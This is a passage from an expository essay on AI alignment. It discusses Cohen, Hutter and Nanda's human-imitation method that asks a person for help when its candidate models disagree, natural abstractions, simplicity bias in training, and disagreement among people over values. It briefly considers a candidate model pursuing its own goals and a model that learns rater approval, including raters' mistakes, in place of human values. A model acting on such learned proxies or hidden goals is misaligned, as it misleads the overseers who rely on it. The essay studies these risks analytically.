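Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, go further and prove that a system imitating a person can keep dangerous events unlikely. The system starts with many candidate models of the person and gives more weight to those that predict the person's actions well. At each step, it considers only the candidates whose weight passes a threshold set by a number $\alpha$. It takes action $a$ with probability

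$$\min_{\pi}\ \pi(a \mid h),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over those candidates and $h$ is everything that has happened so far. These minimums may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks the person to choose. For example, if one candidate gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the system takes the actions with probabilities of 60% and 10%, and asks the person 30% of the time.

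If the true model of the person is among the candidates considered, the lowest probability any candidate assigns to an action can't be higher than the true one, so the system never chooses an action by itself more often than the person would. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely with the system in charge, and that requests for help become rarer over time.

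A test of the method used a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. In 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which would call for a recommendation, the system asked the agent about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 repetitions.

The guarantee requires the true model of the person to be among the candidates, and $\alpha$ to be well below that model's initial weight. Cohen and colleagues call these requirements the main weaknesses of their results, and say the first is often unrealistic because a computer model will never match a person exactly. Five runs of one training procedure are a much poorer set of candidates than the proof assumes. If all five have learned the same simplification, even the lowest of their probabilities may be far too high.

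The proven limit on requests for help is also far too loose to explain how well the system did in the toy example, which had about half a million candidates. If they all started with equal weight, the limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking would be about $10^{50}$, although the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the paper, presents the method as a way to limit what a candidate model with its own goals could accomplish. The method does offer that protection, but it only makes the system about as safe as the person it imitates. If that person would believe the video of the diamond, they would give the same wrong answer when asked, and every accurate model of them would predict it.

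### Convergence on human concepts or on something simpler

Every run converging on the intended rule would be good news. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this is possible. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he put the chance of getting aligned AI by continuing on the current path at about 10%. He connects this hope to *natural abstractions*, which are concepts, such as "tree", that summarise the world so usefully that very different learners would arrive at them. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* lists a similar idea, that the world largely determines which concepts learners use, among the reasons separate runs might converge, but it mostly leaves open whether they do.

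Natural abstractions would help in the stolen diamond example. If the predictor's concepts were close to human ones, the direct translator would need only a few steps and might be simpler than the human simulator.

The argument is stronger for some concepts than for others. Wentworth has since said that the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but he is less sure about human values. Different learners might all have concepts of friendship and pain without having a concept of how people would weigh one against the other. Even a model that represented human values perfectly might not use them to score options. "What raters approve of" is also a useful concept, and if raters make consistent mistakes, it fits their judgments better than human values do.

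*You Are What You Eat* (2025) gives reasons to expect convergence on something else. It argues that training may favour "simplistic and dangerous alternative solutions" over a complex system of human values. The argument draws on a theory of Bayesian inference in which a simpler model can win even if it is less accurate. In the theory's usual approximation, inference from $n$ examples favours the solution with the lowest

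$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. Suppose that a faithful model of human values has $L = 0.50$ and $\lambda = 100$, while a crude rule has $L = 0.52$ and $\lambda = 20$. With 10,000 judgments, the faithful model gains 200 from its lower loss but pays 737 for its complexity, so the crude rule wins. With 100,000 judgments, it gains 2,000 and pays 921, so the faithful model wins.

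More judgments help here only because the crude rule fits them less well than the faithful model does. If both fit equally well, the crude rule wins no matter how many judgments of the same kind people provide. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may behave differently.

Both sides can accept that training makes a repeatable choice, but they disagree about whether it is the one people intend. Experiments with artificial data give the pessimists some support, since networks reliably used the simplest feature regardless of its meaning. Researchers designed those features to be arbitrary, though, and human concepts may have an advantage in real-world data because people developed them to understand that same world.

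### Questions that people have not settled

The argument so far has assumed that human values give one right answer about each new option. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, separate the technical problem of making AI systems act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of deciding which values those should be. They say the normative problem has received relatively little attention, and that people who propose aligning AI with "human preferences" often leave the phrase vague.

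Disagreement between models may not be a failure if people are divided too. Suppose people would split 60% to 40% over some new option, even after long reflection. Five models that each perfectly learned the values of one randomly chosen person would all agree only about 9% of the time. A developer who required unanimity would reject the other 91% of results as unreliable, even though no model had misrepresented the person it learned from.

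Agreement among runs can also hide disagreement among people. Five runs trained on everyone's judgments might all output "yes", as most people would, even though 40% of people object. The developer would learn more by having each run estimate the share of people who would approve. If all five estimates were 60%, the developer would see that the runs agree and that people are divided.

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed already separates these two kinds of uncertainty. If its candidate models disagree about how often the travel agent picks a restaurant with a Michelin star, it may ask her. If they all predict two thirds, it doesn't need to ask, and picks a starred restaurant two thirds of the time. That works for restaurants because clients like variety. Choosing at random in proportion to people's opinions would be a much stranger way to settle a moral disagreement, especially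 if the choice were irreversible.
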